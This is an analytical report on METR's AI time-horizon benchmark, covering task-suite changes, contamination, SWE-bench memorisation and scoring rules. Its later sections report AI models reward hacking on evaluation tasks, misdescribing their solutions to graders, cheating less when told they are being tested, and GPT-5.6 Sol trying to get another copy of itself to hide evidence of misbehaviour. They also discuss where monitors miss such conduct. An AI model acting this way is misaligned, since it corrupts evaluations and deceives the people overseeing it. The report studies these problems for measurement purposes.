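The most clearly uncontaminated tasks in the 2025 paper are recent issues from METR's own code. Models did about as well on them as contractors' times predicted, which is some evidence that those models' horizons were not greatly inflated. But Kwa and colleagues used only five issues and three models, all from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), so the test cannot show whether inflation grew over time.

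A model may have trained on problems similar to a private task even if the task itself never leaked. An appendix to METR's HCAST paper describes each task and lists the tasks by length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the tasks between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours long are machine-learning engineering tasks and capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A developer that wanted a longer horizon could generate practice problems on these topics or buy them from data companies. The post argues that developers have commercial reasons to train on these topics, and it cites OpenAI's stated focus on both for its Codex coding models. It does not accuse any developer of doing so to influence METR's results.

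According to the same post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four, which left it with a horizon of 59 minutes. Most of those six were capture-the-flag contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on cybersecurity because of the risk of misuse. Assuming seven tasks per doubling, the average in that part of the suite, completing three of the six would have raised the model's horizon to about 80 minutes. A developer that started training on security contests could therefore lengthen its models' measured horizons by about a third without any change in their other skills.

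Neither reanalysis could have detected such training, and its effect on the doubling time depends on when it happened. If developers all began practising these topics in 2024, horizons would have risen once and then grown at their earlier rate. If they add more practice with every model, the measured growth rate will be too high for as long as that continues, except to the extent that the practice also helps with other work.

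METR's staff accept much of this criticism. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa wrote that an automatically graded benchmark will overestimate real performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. He also wrote that METR had made only as many tasks as it needed for the main result, which was too few for some analyses of subsets. He still defends the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, because it comes from horizons that span several orders of magnitude.

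Similarly, a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* grants that the measurements of current models are noisy and easy to game, but argues that the evidence for exponential growth also includes the earlier part of the six-year trend and similar trends on other benchmarks. In the comments under his Transformer article, Witkin rejects the evidence from other benchmarks. He argues that developers tune their models for those too, so agreement between benchmarks may only mean that they share the same errors. Settling this disagreement requires tasks unlike those in training, and private tasks do not meet that requirement because their topics overlap with what developers train on.

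Both private-task reanalyses also predate TH2, so they do not test the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The fall in Opus 4.6's horizon implies a bias growing by 0.25 doublings a year. If TH2 had a bias growing at that rate, the corrected doubling time would be about 3.9 months.

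## Results after METR changed its task suite

METR has changed its task suite twice, each time repeating the measurement on partly new tasks. If quirks of the old tasks had produced the growth in horizons, replacing some of those tasks should change the doubling time. The switch to TH1.1 in January 2026 left the long-run doubling time unchanged but shortened the doubling time for recent models by a fifth.

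### How TH1.1 differs from TH1

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also updated 53 existing tasks, of which 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human completion time, and 13 both. All the additions are HCAST tasks that had not passed METR's quality checks in time for the 2025 paper. The tasks METR removed or rewrote included some that models could easily cheat on.

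The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 in TH1.1. METR had timed people on 6 of the original 14 but on only 5 of the 31, so the share of long tasks with a measured human time fell from 43% to 16%. Most of the long tasks TH1.1 added therefore rely on estimates of how long they take people.

METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. It skipped some because developers had withdrawn them and others because they were far behind the leading models when they came out. It also skipped GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the scaffold. For the trend since 2019, METR therefore combined the TH1 horizons of these three models with the new horizons of the later ones.

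| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth in doublings a year, TH1 | Growth in doublings a year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days (joined trend) | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 2.21 | 2.79 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 3.35 | 4.12 |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The three oldest models have the same horizons in both columns, and they strongly influence the slope because they came out years before most of the others. The total growth is also so large that changes to the recent horizons hardly affect the slope. The horizon doubled 13.1 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5 with TH1, and 13.2 times with TH1.1. METR found that the joined trend fits a straight line slightly less well than the old one.

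The other two rows show how much the recent acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. Growth since 2023 was faster than the long-run rate by 0.34 doublings a year on TH1 and by 0.93 on TH1.1, so about three fifths of the acceleration measured with TH1.1 does not appear on TH1. The difference of 0.58 doublings a year is more than twice the bias that the fall in Opus 4.6's horizon on private tasks would imply. But TH1 also shows clear acceleration when the fit starts in 2024, so the new tasks increased the acceleration but did not create it. Growth in that fit was 1.8 times the long-run rate on TH1 and 2.2 times on TH1.1.

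### Why the trend since 2023 became steeper

The horizons of the two oldest re-measured models fell, while those of the newer models rose.

| Model | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
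| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the first and last models in this table, the time horizon doubles 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1. About four fifths of the difference comes from GPT-4's lower horizon on TH1.1, and the rest from Opus 4.5's higher one. The shorter tasks that METR added or rewrote are a more likely cause of GPT-4's drop than the eight-hour tasks. The eight-hour tasks can hardly have lowered its horizon, because it had almost no chance of completing any of them under either suite.

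GPT-4's horizon also lies in a range where the time people need for a task poorly predicts its difficulty for AI. Fithian analyzes results from 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model whose ability falls within the range has no sharply defined horizon, so a modest change in the tasks can change its estimated horizon a lot. Much of the recent trend's slope depends on these early estimates.

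According to METR, the choice of tasks often causes an error of a factor of 2 in either direction. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Tasks of the same length differ in topic and messiness, so whichever kind happens to be common at a given length strongly influences the horizons near it.

Chance alone does not easily explain the steeper trend. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but the old estimate of 165 days is outside the new interval of 107 to 161. METR points out that these intervals describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks. Their results should therefore agree more closely than the intervals suggest. The sets of models also differ somewhat, which could account for part of the gap.

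METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend. It attributes this to having updated the suite without strict rules for which tasks belong in it. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite, and its larger number of long tasks makes estimates of recent horizons more precise. But if the two suites sample different kinds of work, each doubling time could be correct for its own tasks. In that case, the 131-day figure describes growth on the tasks in TH1.1, and a different reasonable selection could give 165 days.

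### Vivaria and Inspect

METR also changed the software that sets up the tasks, runs the models and records their attempts. It moved from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Any effect of the new software on the results would be mixed up with the effect of the new tasks, so METR ran several models on both frameworks.

| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
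|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | not run | not run |

For o3, switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the measured horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised it by 23% on Vivaria and by 53% on Inspect. The task change had a larger effect than the software change, as METR also concluded.

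The software change may have contributed a little to the steeper trend. On the old tasks, moving to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon by 35% but Opus 4.5's by only 7%. A doubling time calculated from those two models alone would be about a tenth shorter on Inspect. The doubling time since 2024 fell by only about a fifth when METR changed both the tasks and the software. But on the new tasks, Inspect and the old software gave nearly the same horizons for the three models METR tried.

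The confidence intervals are too wide to settle this because they include variation between tasks as well as between attempts. METR therefore compared each model's scores task by task, which removes the variation between tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR takes this as evidence that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Average scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only 3 tasks, and METR found no pattern among the outliers.

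Inspect did not cause GPT-4's lower starting point. OpenAI was about to withdraw the March 2023 version, so METR ran it on the new tasks while still using Vivaria, and the model's horizon still fell by 35%.

### When models outgrow the suite

The long tasks added in TH1.1 lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, already describes TH1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete so many of its tasks that it can no longer measure differences between them.

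Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, about as many as Opus 4.5's interval on TH1. At 131 days per doubling, it covers 16 months of progress. Its upper end is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so it comes from extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data.

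Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, on the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page.

A saturated suite can hide progress, as well as magnify the effect of a few lucky successes. Suppose METR measured a model's horizon at 16 hours when it was really 32. If that model were the newest of eleven spaced evenly over three years, the error would lengthen the measured doubling time from the true 131 days to 138. By April 2026, this problem had led the journalist Timothy B. Lee to warn, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

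### The November 2026 suite

For TH2, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human completion times are estimates. Timing people on two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the baselines in the 2025 paper combined. Only about half of that paper's attempts at its longer tasks succeeded.

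On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Press reports of a horizon of about a work week overstate this, since 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days.

Whether a 3.6-month doubling time means that growth has sped up again depends on which earlier estimate it is compared with. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original doubling time as four months, but METR's original estimate was seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023. The new figure, about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days since 2023 on TH1.1, longer than the 89 days since 2024 on TH1.1, and almost identical to the 109 days since 2024 on TH1. It therefore supports fast recent growth but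 is not evidence of further acceleration during 2026.

Growth calculated from horizons on two different suites is also unreliable. If the model with the 27-hour horizon came out between September and November 2026, seven to nine months after Opus 4.6, going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 27 would mean a doubling time of six to eight months, about the long-run rate. But if both models lay on a line that doubles every 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's horizon on TH2 would have been only 5 to 7 hours.

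Either TH1.1 overstated Opus 4.6's horizon or the TH2 tasks are harder for models than older tasks of the same length. The first explanation is credible, since METR's adjustment for errors in human time had already reduced the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The second would make the level of measured horizons differ between the suites, but it would not affect a doubling time measured within one suite.

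In January 2026, Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, or somewhat less than 20 if the long-run trend continued. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra wrote that these software forecasts already felt much too conservative. In November, the best horizon on the new suite was 27 hours, close to the original prediction.

### What errors in the estimated times would do

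Because TH2 relies mainly on estimates of how long tasks take humans, a bias in those estimates that grows with task length could change its doubling time substantially. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, and reaching 27 hours from there takes 4.75 doublings. The figures in the table apply if the human times for the one-hour tasks are right and any error grows evenly on a logarithmic scale up to the 27-hour tasks.

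| True human time of tasks recorded as 27 hours | True doublings from one hour | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | 5.75 | 3.0 months |
| 27 hours | 4.75 | 3.6 months |
| 13.5 hours | 3.75 | 4.6 months |
| 5.4 hours | 2.4 | 7.0 months |

A twofold error in the length of the longest tasks matters more here than it did for the trend since 2019, because it is spread over fewer doublings. If METR's estimates for those tasks were twice the true times, correcting them would add a month to the doubling time. Corrections would bring it back to 7 months only if METR had overstated the length of its 27-hour tasks about fivefold while getting its one-hour tasks right. An error that large is possible for a single task that nobody has timed, but to have this effect, the errors would have to be in the same direction across most of the long tasks.

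Comparing models directly with people avoids having to estimate how long tasks take people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This makes it less likely that inflated human times alone explain the high horizons, although comparing scores doesn't give a doubling time.

### Work that needs judgment

The 27-hour horizon applies to tasks whose answers can be checked. METR also tested models on work where success is harder to define or slow to confirm, because automating AI research would involve a lot of it. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

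Models are improving on the first of these tasks. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier as clearly below its bar, and those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above it. These ratings are not measured in hours, so they cannot give a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months. There are also few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

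The difference matters for the doubling time because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics. A suite of such tasks may therefore measure the abilities that are growing fastest. In the 2025 data, growth was similar on messier and cleaner tasks, but programs scored all of those tasks, so the comparison can't show whether growth is slower on tasks that programs can't score.

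Other evidence from November 2026 points to a large gap between METR's tasks and real work. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite. The investor and author Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons on real work. Faisal reports that his estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as high, or roughly 5 and 11 hours. Naam argues that the gap between forecast and real-world capability has roughly tripled since June, which suggests that horizons on real work double more slowly than METR's. If the ratio had stayed constant, both would double at the same rate.

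### How independent the suites are

Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 155 (68%) were already in TH1, and METR left 102 of those unchanged. The overlap is smaller among the tasks that determine recent horizons. Without the 66 very short SWAA tasks, TH1.1 has 162 tasks, of which 73 are new. If all of METR's updates were to these longer tasks, only 36 of the 162 are unchanged.

A changed doubling time is therefore good evidence that the result depends on the task mix, but an unchanged one would be weaker evidence that the result is sound, because some errors would remain even if METR replaced every task. Bias from timing newcomers or from automatic scoring, for example, would affect both TH1 and TH1.1.

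The tasks added to TH1.1 also do little to rule out contamination. They already belonged to the HCAST collection, so newer models could have trained on any that were public. Newly written tasks are a better safeguard, because a model cannot have memorised solutions to tasks written after its training ended. But if practice on similar problems inflates horizons on TH1.1, it can inflate them on TH2 too.

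## Cheating and faulty scoring in the recorded runs

Even newly written tasks give wrong horizons if the scores don't match what the models did. A model may pass a task by cheating (reward hacking), or fail one for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a broken task.

### How METR finds cheating

In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts a run (one attempt at one task) as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the expected answer that was supposed to be hidden.

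A scoring program can also accept honest work that isn't good enough. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes running an AI agent on a few real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. METR's rule on cheating doesn't cover such runs, so they still count as successes.

In a June 2025 post, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR described increasingly clear examples of cheating from the previous few months, when it had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew users didn't want this behaviour, so METR concluded that they were not misreading their instructions.

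An evaluation produces about 1,000 runs, so reviewers check only the flagged ones. In August 2025, METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating. By February 2026, METR had improved its automatic monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

### Horizons under different scoring rules

METR's standard rule is to mark cheated runs as failures, but it could instead count them as successes or leave them out. The best choice depends on what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Marking the runs as failures underrates a model that could have done the tasks honestly. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, counting the runs as successes overrates it. Leaving them out does too, because the fit then omits runs that would have been failures.

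| Model and date of METR's result | Horizon, cheated runs as failures | Horizon, cheated runs left out | Horizon, cheated runs as successes | Review and cheating found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | not given | not given | AI review of reasoning found many cases |
| GPT-5.4, April 2026 | 5.7 hours | not given | 13 hours | METR's usual review; rate not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | over 270 hours | METR's usual review; highest rate of any public model on the same scaffold |

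The figures for GPT-5.4 are less certain than the others because they come from an AI-generated news report by Smith on METR's preliminary results. The cheating-rate comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol applies to runs with ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

METR does not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. When it left out the cheated runs, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, spans 9.8 doublings, or three and a half years of progress at 131 days per doubling. The 270-hour figure is about nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. Based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR believed that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. This makes 270 hours implausible, but it doesn't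 show whether 11.3 hours is too low.

### Whether the gap grows with release date

The choice of scoring rule changes the doubling time only if the gap between the two horizons differs between older and newer models. The gap is log₂(13/5.7), or 1.2 doublings, for GPT-5.4 and at least log₂(270/11.3), or 4.6 doublings, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on 11 weeks later.

Part of this increase of 3.4 doublings comes from the limits of the suite, because the same number of cheated runs produces a wider gap for a model near the suite's upper end. The increase therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated ten times as often as GPT-5.4.

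To see what the gap could do to a trend, take eleven models spaced evenly over three years, whose horizons double every 131 days under METR's standard rule. Suppose the first nine never cheated and the last two have the gaps of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a least-squares fit, each doubling of error adds 0.12 doublings a year to the slope if it is in the second-newest model and 0.15 if it is in the newest. Counting cheated runs as successes would then add

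0.12 × 1.2 + 0.15 × 4.6 ≈ 0.84 doublings a year

Growth would rise by 0.84 doublings a year, from 2.79 to 3.63, and the doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 100. The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 had a smaller effect, adding 0.58 doublings a year to the trend since 2023.

METR's published doubling times don't contain this error, because its standard rule removes the cheating that its reviewers find. The 131-day figure also predates both models. The scoring rule also affects which models belong in the trend, since METR fits the line to models that were state of the art. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol exceed the 12 hours that METR had already measured for Claude Opus 4.6 only when cheated runs count as successes. Even then, they might not be state of the art, because the same rule could also raise Opus 4.6's horizon.

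Two pairs of figures are too few to establish a lasting trend, and later models seem to cheat less. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), written under a pseudonym, reports tests on an unfinished benchmark for cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If later models also cheat less on METR's tasks, the gap between the two scoring rules should have narrowed since June.

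METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also change how often a model cheats. A new suite could therefore have a smaller gap because its instructions are clearer, even if the models had not changed.

### Failures that hide ability

Capable models sometimes fail because a task is broken or ambiguous, because they run out of time or tokens, or because the scaffold mishandles their output. METR looks for these problems at several stages. Before the main runs, it adjusts the scaffold and can choose either ReAct or an agent program from the model's developer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. After the runs, it checks whether the model's token budget was large enough. It also restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, and sometimes repairs tasks.

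OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and instructions for setting up Codex. The "railfree" version presumably had fewer of the safeguards that can make a model refuse a task. A refusal on a cybersecurity task would look like a lack of skill. A model could also fail on purpose, but METR's AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to have done so.

METR has corrected some problems, for example by repairing or dropping faulty tasks when it built TH1.1. But its account of its review doesn't mention searching failed runs for correct answers that the scoring program rejected. Wrongly rejected answers may be harder to notice than cheating, because reviewers expect models to fail hard tasks.

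A simple calculation shows how much broken tasks could matter. Suppose a share e of tasks at every length is impossible to pass. A model's success rate is then (1 − e) times the rate on the logistic curve, and it crosses 50% at

t = h(1 − 2e)^(1/β)

where h is the horizon the model would have if every task worked. With β = 1, a suite with 10% broken tasks lowers the 50% horizon by 20% and halves the 80% horizon. With 20% broken tasks, the 50% horizon falls by 40% and the 80% horizon drops to zero, because even a perfect model could never do better than 80%. METR gives the same argument for higher reliability: if faulty tasks capped scores at 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

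Broken tasks spread evenly over all lengths would bias the level of the 50% horizon but not its growth rate. Long tasks are more likely to be broken, however, because fewer people have completed them. If about six of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more were impossible and all the short tasks worked, the newest models' horizons would be too low by up to 40%, or 0.74 doublings, while GPT-4's would be correct. An error of 0.74 doublings over the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would lower measured growth by 0.25 doublings a year. The true doubling time would then be 120 days instead of the 131 METR measured.

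### What reviewers can miss

METR's standard rule works only for cheating that reviewers notice. Suppose they catch four out of five cheated runs, and each run has the same effect on the logarithm of the horizon. The missed runs would then inflate the horizon by a quarter as many doublings as the caught runs would have if they had been missed. For GPT-5.4, that is 0.3 doublings, which would put its true horizon at 4.6 hours instead of 5.7. If the bias had grown evenly from zero since GPT-4, correcting it would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 136.

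For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same share of missed runs would mean an error of about 1.1 doublings, a true horizon of about 5 hours and a corrected doubling time of about 150 days. These figures probably overstate the effect, because each success moves the horizon less once the estimate is back within the suite's range. Still, even if reviewers always catch the same share of cheating, the slope can be wrong if models cheat more over time.

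Human reviewers can also dismiss a correct warning. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. METR's reviewers make the same kind of judgment when deciding which flagged runs to rescore, but they work in groups and don't rely on one quick reading.

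In another test, peralice added one sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). These results came from only a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They suggest that a low cheating rate in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. This matters less for time horizons, since a run without cheating gives a valid score whatever the model's reason for not cheating. The danger for time horizons is cheating that has become harder to detect. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a task with a known scoring weakness, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

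METR similarly wrote that it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had not trained the model against its written reasoning, since such training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

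Reviewing runs is least effective at detecting contamination. A model that reproduces a remembered solution breaks no task rule and exploits no bug, and its answer may be correct. Reading its reasoning may not help. In a 2025 study, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect that the model had used it. Monitoring was less reliable for simpler reasoning, and recalling a solution may require no written reasoning.

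A search for copied text, like METR's simple checks on Opus 4.6, can find a solution that a model repeats closely but may miss one that it has rewritten. Speed isn't a reliable sign of memory either, because models often write code in one go that a person would build up in steps. A run that goes straight to the right answer can therefore look the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

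## Comparison with SWE-bench and its cleaned successors

METR keeps most of its tasks private, so outsiders can't check how well models remember them. They can check this for SWE-bench Verified, because all of its tasks and solutions are public. METR has also measured time horizons on SWE-bench Verified, where they doubled about twice as fast as on METR's own tasks.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

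The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from issues (bug reports and feature requests) that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. A model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The changed code must then pass a set of tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

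Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues were too vague to solve. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It also collected estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who knew the code, in four categories: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

To calculate horizons, Kwa and colleagues set each task's length to the geometric mean of its category's limits, which is 3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours or 8 hours. Only three tasks are in the longest category.

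### The horizon trend and the time estimates

METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a doubling time of under 3 months on SWE-bench Verified. The paper it announced puts the doubling time at about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
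| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 18 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 29 min | 17 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified but less than 5-fold on METR's tasks. The difference is 3.2 doublings over 13 months.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the faster growth to annotators underestimating how long the easier tasks take, and their timing checks let us estimate the size of this effect. The annotators estimated 3.9 minutes for tasks in the shortest category and 120 minutes for tasks in the one-to-four-hour category, a difference of 4.9 doublings. METR's contractors needed 33 and 132 minutes, a difference of only 2 doublings. If the error shrinks evenly between those points, horizons grow about 2.5 times as fast when measured by annotators'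 estimates as when measured by contractors' times. Correcting for this lengthens the doubling time from 70 days to about 173, which is longer than the 143 days on METR's tasks.

The time estimates could therefore explain the whole difference, but the correction is very rough. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on the four tasks from the shortest category. Moving the average of those times up or down by one standard error gives corrected doubling times from about 125 to 280 days. The two earliest models also have horizons of about a minute, well below the 3.9 minutes assigned to the shortest tasks, so their horizons depend on extrapolating the fitted curve.

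Contamination could instead explain the difference, but only if it inflated o1's horizon about nine times as much as GPT-4's. This is less likely because nearly nine tenths of the original SWE-bench issues date from before 2023, so developers could have included most of the fixes in the training data of all six models. Newer models would have had to memorise the same fixes much better, or train on copies of the benchmark posted after its release.

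### How much models remember

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether models had memorised tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the solution, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to find out what that model remembered. All three reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when the prompt identified the task only by its ID.

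GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks, 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added in about version 4.1 of the software, which could only have come from training. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorisation adds to a score, and it tested only recent models, so its results can't show whether the effect has grown.

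Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect on scores by disguising the code. They reworded the issues, renamed the projects' files and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. A program translated the model's commands and edits back so the original tests could still score the result.

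The last column of the table converts changes in score into rough changes in horizon. It uses METR's finding that, on average, doubling the length of one of METR's own tasks multiplies a model's odds of failure by about 1.8. The conversion treats all SWE-bench tasks as equally long, so it probably slightly understates the changes in horizon.

| Model | Score on original code | Score on disguised code | Horizon on original code relative to disguised code |
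|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 1.7 times |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 1.4 times |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 most exposed tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 2.0 times |

These gaps amount to between half a doubling and one doubling. Even if the 2023 models gained nothing from familiar code and o1 gained as much as the most affected model here, that would explain less than a third of the 3.2 doublings. Rewording the issues may not remove all the benefit of memorisation, since a model that still recognises an issue could recall how the developers fixed it.

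The gaps also reflect knowledge that isn't contamination. In the three models for which Chen and colleagues tested each change separately, the new names caused most of the fall, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issues lowered them by at most 2. Familiarity with Django, a popular framework for building websites, can help a model find the right file faster, and it would help with new Django bugs too. In one Django task, the disguise increased the number of steps from 37 to 217, but the model submitted the same fix.

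Other tests of memory have the same difficulty. Before the main experiment, Chen and colleagues had experts reveal each issue to the models a piece at a time, without showing them any code. For more than 65% of tasks, the models gave details they had not been told. For more than 18%, they recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests. The 65% figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model can sometimes guess. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues (2025) found that models could name the correct file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Only the difference between these rates is good evidence that the benchmark's tasks are unusually familiar.

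Some evidence suggests that stronger models memorise more. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests whether models can build whole programs from a specification, using public projects as the reference, and measures what share of the 12-token sequences in a model's code also occur in the original. The share exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on two tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, and on none for eight other models. If the leading models of each period memorise more than their predecessors did, contamination makes task horizons appear to grow faster than they do. But the three models with high overlap all come from Anthropic, so its choice of training data could also explain the result.

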